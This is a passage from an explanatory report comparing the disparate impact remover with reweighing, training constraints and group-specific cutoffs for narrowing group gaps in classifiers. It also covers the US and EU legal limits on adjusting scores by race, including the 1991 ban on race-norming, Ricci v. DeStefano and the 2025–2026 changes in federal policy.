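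Another possible cause is that they didn't repair the test data. They describe applying the remover to the artificial training records and measuring fairness on real ones. If they left the real records unrepaired, the classifier applied a cutoff learned from repaired scores to unrepaired ones. In the ten-person example, that undid the repair completely. Dang and colleagues also describe the remover as a change to the training data, so they may have left their test data unrepaired too.

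#### Whether the type of model explains the conflict

In the college study by Gándara and colleagues, the remover worked better with decision trees and random forests than with linear models. Neither newer study found such a pattern. Dang and colleagues got similar results from logistic regression and from XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Angelozzi and Arcolezi reached the same broad conclusions with logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost.

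The type of model can matter within one study, but it doesn't explain the disagreement between studies. The studies also differ in how they coded yes/no columns, whether the classifier could see the protected attribute, whether they repaired the test records, and which kind of fairness they measured. Any of these differences could make a working repair seem to do nothing. A college that finds no effect should check them before giving up on the method.

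### Other ways to narrow the gap

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, tested the main alternatives to the disparate impact remover, but not the remover itself. Their classifiers used records of 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States to predict which patients would drop out early, so that clinics could offer those patients more support.

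Without any correction, the classifiers wrongly predicted dropout far more often for Black patients than for White patients. With logistic regression, the published figures imply false positive rates of about 65% for Black patients and 35% for White patients. Removing race and the other sensitive attributes from the data left overall performance largely unchanged and did not eliminate the differences. The table shows the gap between the two false positive rates, in percentage points, averaged over 10 runs.

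| Classifier | No correction | Reweighing | Constraint during training | Group-specific cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | not tested | 19.9 |

These reductions are large, but Wang and colleagues found that they often came with more errors for at least one group. The group-specific cutoffs narrowed the racial gap by wrongly flagging fewer Black patients and more White patients. In some cases, the false positive rate rose in both groups even though the gap between them shrank.

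#### Reweighing

Reweighing uses this formula to decide how much each training record counts:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) ÷ share of people with both

Suppose a college has equal numbers of White and Black students, and 72% of the White students and 56% of the Black students graduated, for an overall rate of 64%. Each White graduate gets a weight of 0.64 ÷ 0.72 = 0.89, and each Black graduate gets 0.64 ÷ 0.56 = 1.14. Among students who did not graduate, each White student gets 0.36 ÷ 0.28 = 1.29 and each Black student gets 0.36 ÷ 0.44 = 0.82. In the weighted data, both groups have a graduation rate of 64%.

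This guarantees that group and label are unrelated in the weighted training data, but it does not guarantee the same for the classifier's predictions. Because White non-graduates now count for more, the classifier may learn to predict failure for students who resemble them, including some White graduates. In experiments with six types of classifier, *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that when the groups' base rates differed, reweighting raised the false negative rate of the group with the higher base rate. The increase was 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points when that group was a minority and 1.4 to 2.3 points when it was the majority.

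Wang and colleagues think reweighing is a reasonable first choice for an organization that can retrain its model and wants to change as little else as possible. With reweighing, a college also doesn't have to repair new applicants' records.

#### Constraints during training

The training-time method in the table is exponentiated gradient reduction, which reweights the training records over several rounds to keep a gap between groups within a limit. The user can choose the gap, such as the difference in selection rates or in false positive rates, so this method is better than the remover for a college mainly concerned with one kind of mistake.

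The limit applies to the training data, so the gap can be wider among new applicants. The final model is a random mixture of the classifiers from the different rounds, so two identical applicants can get different decisions. The method also needs a type of model that handles weighted records well, which is why Wang and colleagues left out the neural network.

#### Group-specific cutoffs

The third approach keeps the trained model and gives each group its own cutoff. The college can set the cutoffs so that the groups' selection rates or error rates are equal on past data, sometimes by choosing randomly among applicants near a cutoff. It must know each new applicant's group, as it must with the remover. Unlike the remover, this approach keeps applicants within each group in the order of their original predictions, except where it chooses randomly.

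Angelozzi and Arcolezi found that adjusting a model's output gave the best results overall. The better of two such methods beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of their comparisons and the best training-time method in 79.2%. They scored methods by combining accuracy or a similar measure with the gap between groups in either selection rates or false negatives.

Moving the cutoff works poorly when a model gives almost everyone a score close to 0 or 1, because it then changes few decisions. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why a gap of 19.9 points remained with the neural network. They recommend the approach for organizations that can't retrain their model, for example because they bought it from a vendor.

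#### When to choose the remover

| Method | What it changes | What it guarantees | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact remover | Feature values | With a full repair and few ties, each feature has nearly the same distribution in every group | Sharing data with people who should not learn anyone's group |
| Reweighing | The influence of each training record | Group and label are unrelated in the weighted training data | A model that the college can retrain, with features it wants to keep |
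| Constraint during training | The search for a classifier | The chosen gap stays within a limit on the training data | Controlling one particular gap |
| Group-specific cutoffs | The score each group needs | Equal rates on the data used to set the cutoffs | A model that the college cannot retrain |

A college that only wants to narrow the gap in its own classifier's decisions has little reason, based on the evidence, to start with the remover. Reweighing is simpler and has done better in most direct comparisons, and adjusted cutoffs have often done better still. The college can test all four methods with the same data splits, number of places and rule for choosing.

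The remover is the only one of the four methods that tries to hide group membership in the data. Lazri and colleagues describe why this matters at banks, which commonly have a compliance team that is allowed to see customers' race and a modeling team that is not. The modeling team should not be able to deduce race from the data it receives. Reweighing and group-specific cutoffs would not help, because they leave race as easy to deduce from the features as before. A compliance team that uses the remover this way should still run the guessing test on the repaired data.

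## Using the repaired model: race data and the law

A classifier trained on repaired scores learns a cutoff for repaired scores, so a college has to repair each new applicant's scores before applying the classifier. To do this, the college needs the applicant's race, the past distribution of scores in each group, and the target distribution. American law limits the use of race in this step and has forbidden a very similar practice in hiring since 1991.

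### Repairing one new record

Suppose a new applicant scores 58 on the test from the ten-person example. If she belongs to group B, her score is three fifths of the way from the group's third-lowest score, 55, to its fourth-lowest, 60. The repaired values at those ranks are 62.5 and 70, so her repaired score is 67. If she belongs to group A, her score is four fifths of the way from 50 to 60, where the repaired values are 45 and 52.5, so her repaired score is 51. With a pass mark of 64, she passes only if she belongs to group B.

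AIF360 can't do this calculation from stored distributions. Its remover has only a combined "fit and transform" step, which works out a repair and applies it to the same data. According to a note in the code, new data will get the same treatment as the training data only if each group's features have the same distribution in both. A college that runs the step on its new applicants alone therefore computes a new repair, which may not match the one applied to its classifier's training data.

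The mismatch is worst when one applicant arrives alone. Hers is the only score in the data, so the formula also uses it as the target, and she keeps her 58. If someone from group A with a score of 80 arrives with her, both receive 69, so her result depends on who else applied that day. A college with a single deadline can repair all its applicants' scores together, but a lender that decides on loans one at a time can't.

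MATLAB lets a user learn a repair once and apply it to later records. An AIF360 user can either write their own code to look up the repaired values or add each new record to the old data and rerun the repair, which is slow and slightly changes everyone else's values.

### When the applicants change

A stored repair goes out of date. Suppose schools improve and the next five applicants from group B each score 15 points higher than the last five, while group A's scores stay the same. The table shows the old repair applied to both groups. One applicant from group B scores higher than anyone in that group's stored data, and in this example she receives the highest stored value.

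| Rank, from lowest | Group A, new scores | Group A, old repair | Group B, new scores | Group B, old repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 55 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 52.5 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 62.5 | 70 | 78.3 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 82.5 |
| 5 | 90 | 82.5 | 90 | 82.5 |

Without repair, three people in each group would pass at 64. The old repair passes two from group A and four from group B, so it creates a disparity.

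Computing a new repair from the new applicants would restore equal pass rates but would also change what a repaired score of 70 means. The classifier would then need retraining, but the college won't know for years which of the new applicants earn degrees. A reasonable compromise is to compare each new class's distributions with the stored ones, group by group, and to stop using the repair if they differ by more than chance would explain.

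### When race is missing

Some applicants decline to state their race, and some organizations never ask. A college could treat the blanks as a separate group and rank those applicants among themselves, but the people who decline may have little in common. The repair also gives applicants a reason to answer strategically, because the applicant with 58 gains 16 points by reporting group B instead of group A.

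Another option is to guess a person's race. American lenders and regulators often do this with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses the person's surname and where they live. The method does poorly with people who changed their surname after an interracial marriage.

Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, tested how such errors affect the disparate impact remover and five other methods. They first took a dataset of criminal defendants whose race was known and one of credit card customers whose gender was known. They then changed the recorded group of a growing share of people, from none to all, and trained random forests at each of 11 levels of error.

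For most methods, the disparate impact ratio rose steadily as the group labels became more accurate. For the remover and for group-specific cutoffs, the ratio was lowest when the labels were no better than random, and rose as they became either more or less accurate. These were the only two of the six methods that also needed the protected attribute in the test data. If every label is wrong, the two groups have swapped names, so both methods work as well as with perfect labels.

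The third dataset was more realistic. Wang and Singh predicted the party of 736 American politicians from their posts on Twitter and used three existing models to guess each politician's gender. The guesses were right for 83% to 88% of the men but only 57% to 68% of the women. Without correction, the disparate impact ratio was 0.52.

| Method | Ratio with actual gender | Ratio with guessed gender, range over three models |
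|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact remover | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.68 |
| Resampling | 0.90 | 0.68 to 0.70 |
| Reweighting | 0.91 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.86 | 0.67 to 0.68 |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 0.89 | 0.72 to 0.73 |
| Group-specific cutoffs | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.71 |

When gender was guessed, every method still helped, and balanced accuracy stayed at about 83%. But none passed the 0.8 mark, which all of them had passed with actual gender.

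Wang and Singh conclude that the remover is the least sensitive to errors in the group labels, and they recommend it when those labels are only about 75% accurate. Their results for the politicians don't support that advice. A method whose ratio falls more is still the better choice if it ends up with a higher ratio, and with guessed gender the remover's ratio was at or near the lowest of the six. It fell the least partly because it was already the lowest with actual gender. The ratio for exponentiated gradient reduction fell about as little and ended up higher.

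The ratios also don't show how a wrong guess affects an applicant. If the college mistakes the applicant with 58 for a member of group A, she gets 51 instead of 67. Guessing race doesn't avoid the legal question either, because the college is still adjusting scores based on race.

### Models that do not see race

An organization that is not allowed to use race when making decisions can use it only in training, then apply a classifier that doesn't take race as an input. Reweighting and exponentiated gradient reduction both work this way when the user leaves race out of the features. Applying the remover only to the training data also produces such a classifier, but it may leave the gap unchanged, as the ten-person example showed.

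Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object that a blind model trained to equalize selection rates must infer each person's probable group from other features, and then favors people who resemble the disadvantaged group.

They demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Women averaged 5 years of work experience and men 11, and past hiring had depended on experience alone. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had not affected hiring. A classifier trained with a constraint on the gap in hiring rates hired women at 1.05 times the rate of men, but it did so by favoring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience who would otherwise have been hired were rejected because their hair was short, and some less experienced men were hired because theirs was long.

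Real features produce a milder version of this. Lipton and colleagues took about 9,000 applications to a master's program in computer science, where men and women had nearly equal admission rates, and simulated discrimination by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features revealed little about gender. A model trained to guess gender from them, given one random woman and one random man, would rate the woman as more likely to be female only 59% of the time. Even so, the blind method rejected 43 students whom an ordinary classifier would have admitted, including five women whose records looked typical of men.

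*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which builds on this work, describes how a blind model could reach parity by favoring applicants in human-computer interaction, which more women have chosen, over applicants in machine learning. A woman in machine learning would then be worse off for having entered a field with few women.

#### Why separate cutoffs are more accurate

Lipton and colleagues also prove that no blind rule can be more accurate than separate cutoffs. Suppose a college has decided to select 60% of each group. The most accurate method is to select the 60% of each group with the highest chance of success, which means using a separate cutoff for each group. A blind rule that selects the same shares but different people must replace someone with a higher chance of success with someone with a lower one.

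In the admissions data, the ordinary classifier had a disparate impact ratio of 0.71, and the blind method could not get above 0.78. Separate cutoffs reached about the same ratio as the blind method with the same accuracy, but they could also reach nearly 1 while losing less than one more percentage point of accuracy. The difference was larger in the census income data, where the blind method left the ratio at about 0.3 and separate cutoffs raised it to 0.53 with no greater loss of accuracy.

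The proof assumes that the college knows each applicant's true chance of success. If the college has had few students from a group, its estimates for that group may be poor, and the cutoffs that are best in theory may not be best in practice. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct.

The disparate impact remover uses race when the college applies it to new applicants, and it preserves rank within each group, so it doesn't have the hair-length problem. But it treats people differently by race as openly as separate cutoffs do. The proof also applies to it, so at the same selection rates it can't be more accurate than the best separate cutoffs.

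#### Group-blind optimal transport

Zhou and Mareček's *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) describes a repair that aims to hide group membership without knowing anyone's race, either when working out the repair or when applying it. The method needs only the two groups' distributions in a wider population, for example from a census, and it applies the same rule to everyone.

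One rule for both groups can sometimes be enough. Suppose that 50, 60, 70 and 80 are the scores of 10%, 40%, 10% and 40% of group A, and of 20%, 30%, 20% and 30% of group B. If the rule changes 50 and 60 to 55, and 70 and 80 to 75, half of each group has each new score. The two groups' score distributions now match, and people who scored 70 or 80 still rank above those who scored 50 or 60.

The approach fails when one group scores higher throughout, which is the usual reason for wanting a repair. Suppose 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of group A score 50, 60, 70 and 80, and the shares are reversed in group B. A single rule can make the groups match by giving people who scored 50 or 80 one new score and people who scored 60 or 70 another. No rule based on this score alone can select both groups at equal rates and consistently favor higher scorers. Adding other features makes more rules possible, but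 some people may then gain or lose because of traits like hair length.

### Score adjustment and the Civil Rights Act of 1991

In the 1980s, state employment offices in the United States gave job seekers the General Aptitude Test Battery and referred the highest scorers to employers. With the encouragement of the US Employment Service, many offices converted each raw score to a percentile within one of three groups: Black, Hispanic, and everyone else. People called this within-group score conversion, or race-norming.

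Quantile repair ranks people within groups in the same way, and its only extra step is to convert each rank back into a score. Apart from ties, an employer who hires from the top down will choose the same people whether it uses fully repaired scores or within-group percentiles.

Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. When choosing people for jobs or promotions, an employer may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An American employer therefore can't lawfully run the remover on applicants' test scores by race or sex, even at a low repair level. The ban also covers separate cutoffs for such tests, which Lipton and colleagues found to be the most accurate way to narrow the gap.

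The ban covers tests. It is less clear how it applies to other features, such as years of experience, or to a score a classifier computes from many features, but the general ban on disparate treatment applies to those too.

### Ricci v. DeStefano

The firefighters' exam that Feldman and colleagues repaired comes from the leading case on this subject. New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams on which white candidates did much better than Black candidates. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in their favor.

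The majority held that throwing out the results because of race was disparate treatment. An employer can justify this only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case, and a large statistical gap alone is not enough. The majority also cited the 1991 ban, reasoning that if an employer can't rescore a test by race, it can hardly discard the whole test to get a better racial balance.

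#### Is a repair disparate treatment?

The argument for yes is that two applicants with the same score of 58 receive repaired scores of 67 and 51 only because of their race. The group that loses can also name people who would have passed, as the New Haven firefighters could.

The Justice Department now goes further. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel opinion mentioned at the start, maintains that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. That would also put blind classifiers trained for parity in doubt. The opinion cites limited support for this position. It relies on Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a race-neutral school admissions policy, and on a 2026 ruling, *Louisiana v. Callais*, that strict scrutiny applies when race played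 a role in a government decision.

Supporters of repair can answer that *Ricci* allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. Lipton and colleagues say that blind methods fit this part of the ruling fairly well, since the employer uses race only while designing the model. They also warn that if a blind model's features completely reveal race, it deserves as much legal suspicion as a model that uses race directly. The remover is harder to defend as test design, because it needs each person's race after they have taken the test.

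A second answer is that a repair corrects the measurement. If a test scores Black applicants 100 points too low, adding 100 points treats them the same as everyone else. Courts have accepted a similar argument about sex. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court allowed the FBI to require 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees because the two standards could demand the same level of fitness. That argument rests on physical differences between men and women, so it does little to justify adjusting a written test by race, and the 1991 ban has no exception for biased tests.

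The third answer is that the Supreme Court has allowed some voluntary affirmative action by employers, in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). Both rulings still stand, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026). But neither involved changing anyone's test score. In June 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action plans. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

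Former EEOC leaders dispute the Justice Department's reading of *Ricci*. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary of their reply, the department relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined and ignores how the majority reconciled the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact. The former leaders' reading is better, since the majority's test sometimes allows an employer to act to avoid disparate-impact liability. But their reading doesn't make the remover legal in hiring, because the ban on adjusting scores is separate and explicit.

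### Where federal policy stands

In April 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). Since then, agencies have dropped investigations and rewritten their own rules. They can't repeal statutes, so the result differs among employment, credit and education.

#### Employment

In a letter to the EEOC's chair, Representative Bobby Scott cites the agency's September 2025 announcement that it would end disparate-impact investigations. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel proposed a much narrower reading of the law. Under the statute, a worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that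 has less impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

According to the opinion, the employer needs only a rational business purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests and SAT scores are related to the job. The Justice Department announced that businesses can use such tests without fear of violating the law merely because groups' results differ.

That assurance is too strong, because private and state-law claims remain and courts don't have to follow the opinion. CBS News reports that the opinion will probably make claims taken to the EEOC harder for employees to win.

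The EEOC also plans to withdraw its part of the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. The withdrawal would not change how the other agencies that adopted the guidelines apply them.

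Employers are now unsure whether to test for disparate impact at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Comparing selection rates changes nobody's score, so the 1991 ban doesn't forbid it. The risk comes from how the employer responds to the results. The safest response is to look for a model that predicts job performance equally well with a smaller gap in selection rates, since a private plaintiff could win by finding one first.

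#### Credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, with exceptions such as the data they must collect on home loans. The Act also forbids lenders to discriminate by race in any part of a credit decision, so a bank that repaired applicants' incomes by race, actual or guessed, would risk a claim of disparate treatment.

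The main exception has been special purpose credit programs, which lenders design for underserved groups. Federal support for these programs has weakened. In June 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew an advisory opinion on them (Lee, 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*). Two months later, seven agencies withdrew guidance that had encouraged them (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

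Federal enforcement against disparate impact in lending has largely stopped. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement in August 2026, joining the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and others. The bureau has also cut back Regulation B. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over this change on October 29, challenging the removal or narrowing of three protections. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

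#### Education

The 1991 ban doesn't cover college admissions, but in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down admissions programs that considered applicants' race. An American college that used the remover by race to decide whom to admit would very likely break the law, because it would be raising some test scores because the applicants are Black and lowering others because the applicants are White. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programs, also covers decisions about tutoring and other support.

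Students have little federal protection against disparate impact. Private individuals have not been able to sue over it under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so students depended on federal agencies to enforce the rules against it. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. The Education Department wrote separate regulations, and a college should check what they currently require.

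These limits apply to decisions about people. A college can still repair a copy of its records to find out how much its classifier relies on race, as Adler and colleagues did in their audits, as long as nobody's admission or support depends on the repaired values.

### Sensitive data under EU law

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and several other sensitive matters. Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act adds an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those used for school and university admissions, hiring, and judging creditworthiness.

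The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, are insufficient for the purpose. The provider must limit access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex and age are not on the list of specially protected data, so a repair for either doesn't need the exception. Ordinary data protection rules still apply.

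The exception suits methods that need sensitive data only during development, such as reweighting. It suits the disparate impact remover poorly, because that method needs every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the system is in use. Article 10 deals with the data used to train, validate and test a system, so a provider would have to argue that it also covers live decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organizations that only use them, so the regulation's text may have changed.

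Being allowed to process the data does not make it legal to treat people differently. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits direct discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in employment, education and services, but it lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to origin. Whether a college could adjust an applicant's score would therefore depend partly on national law.
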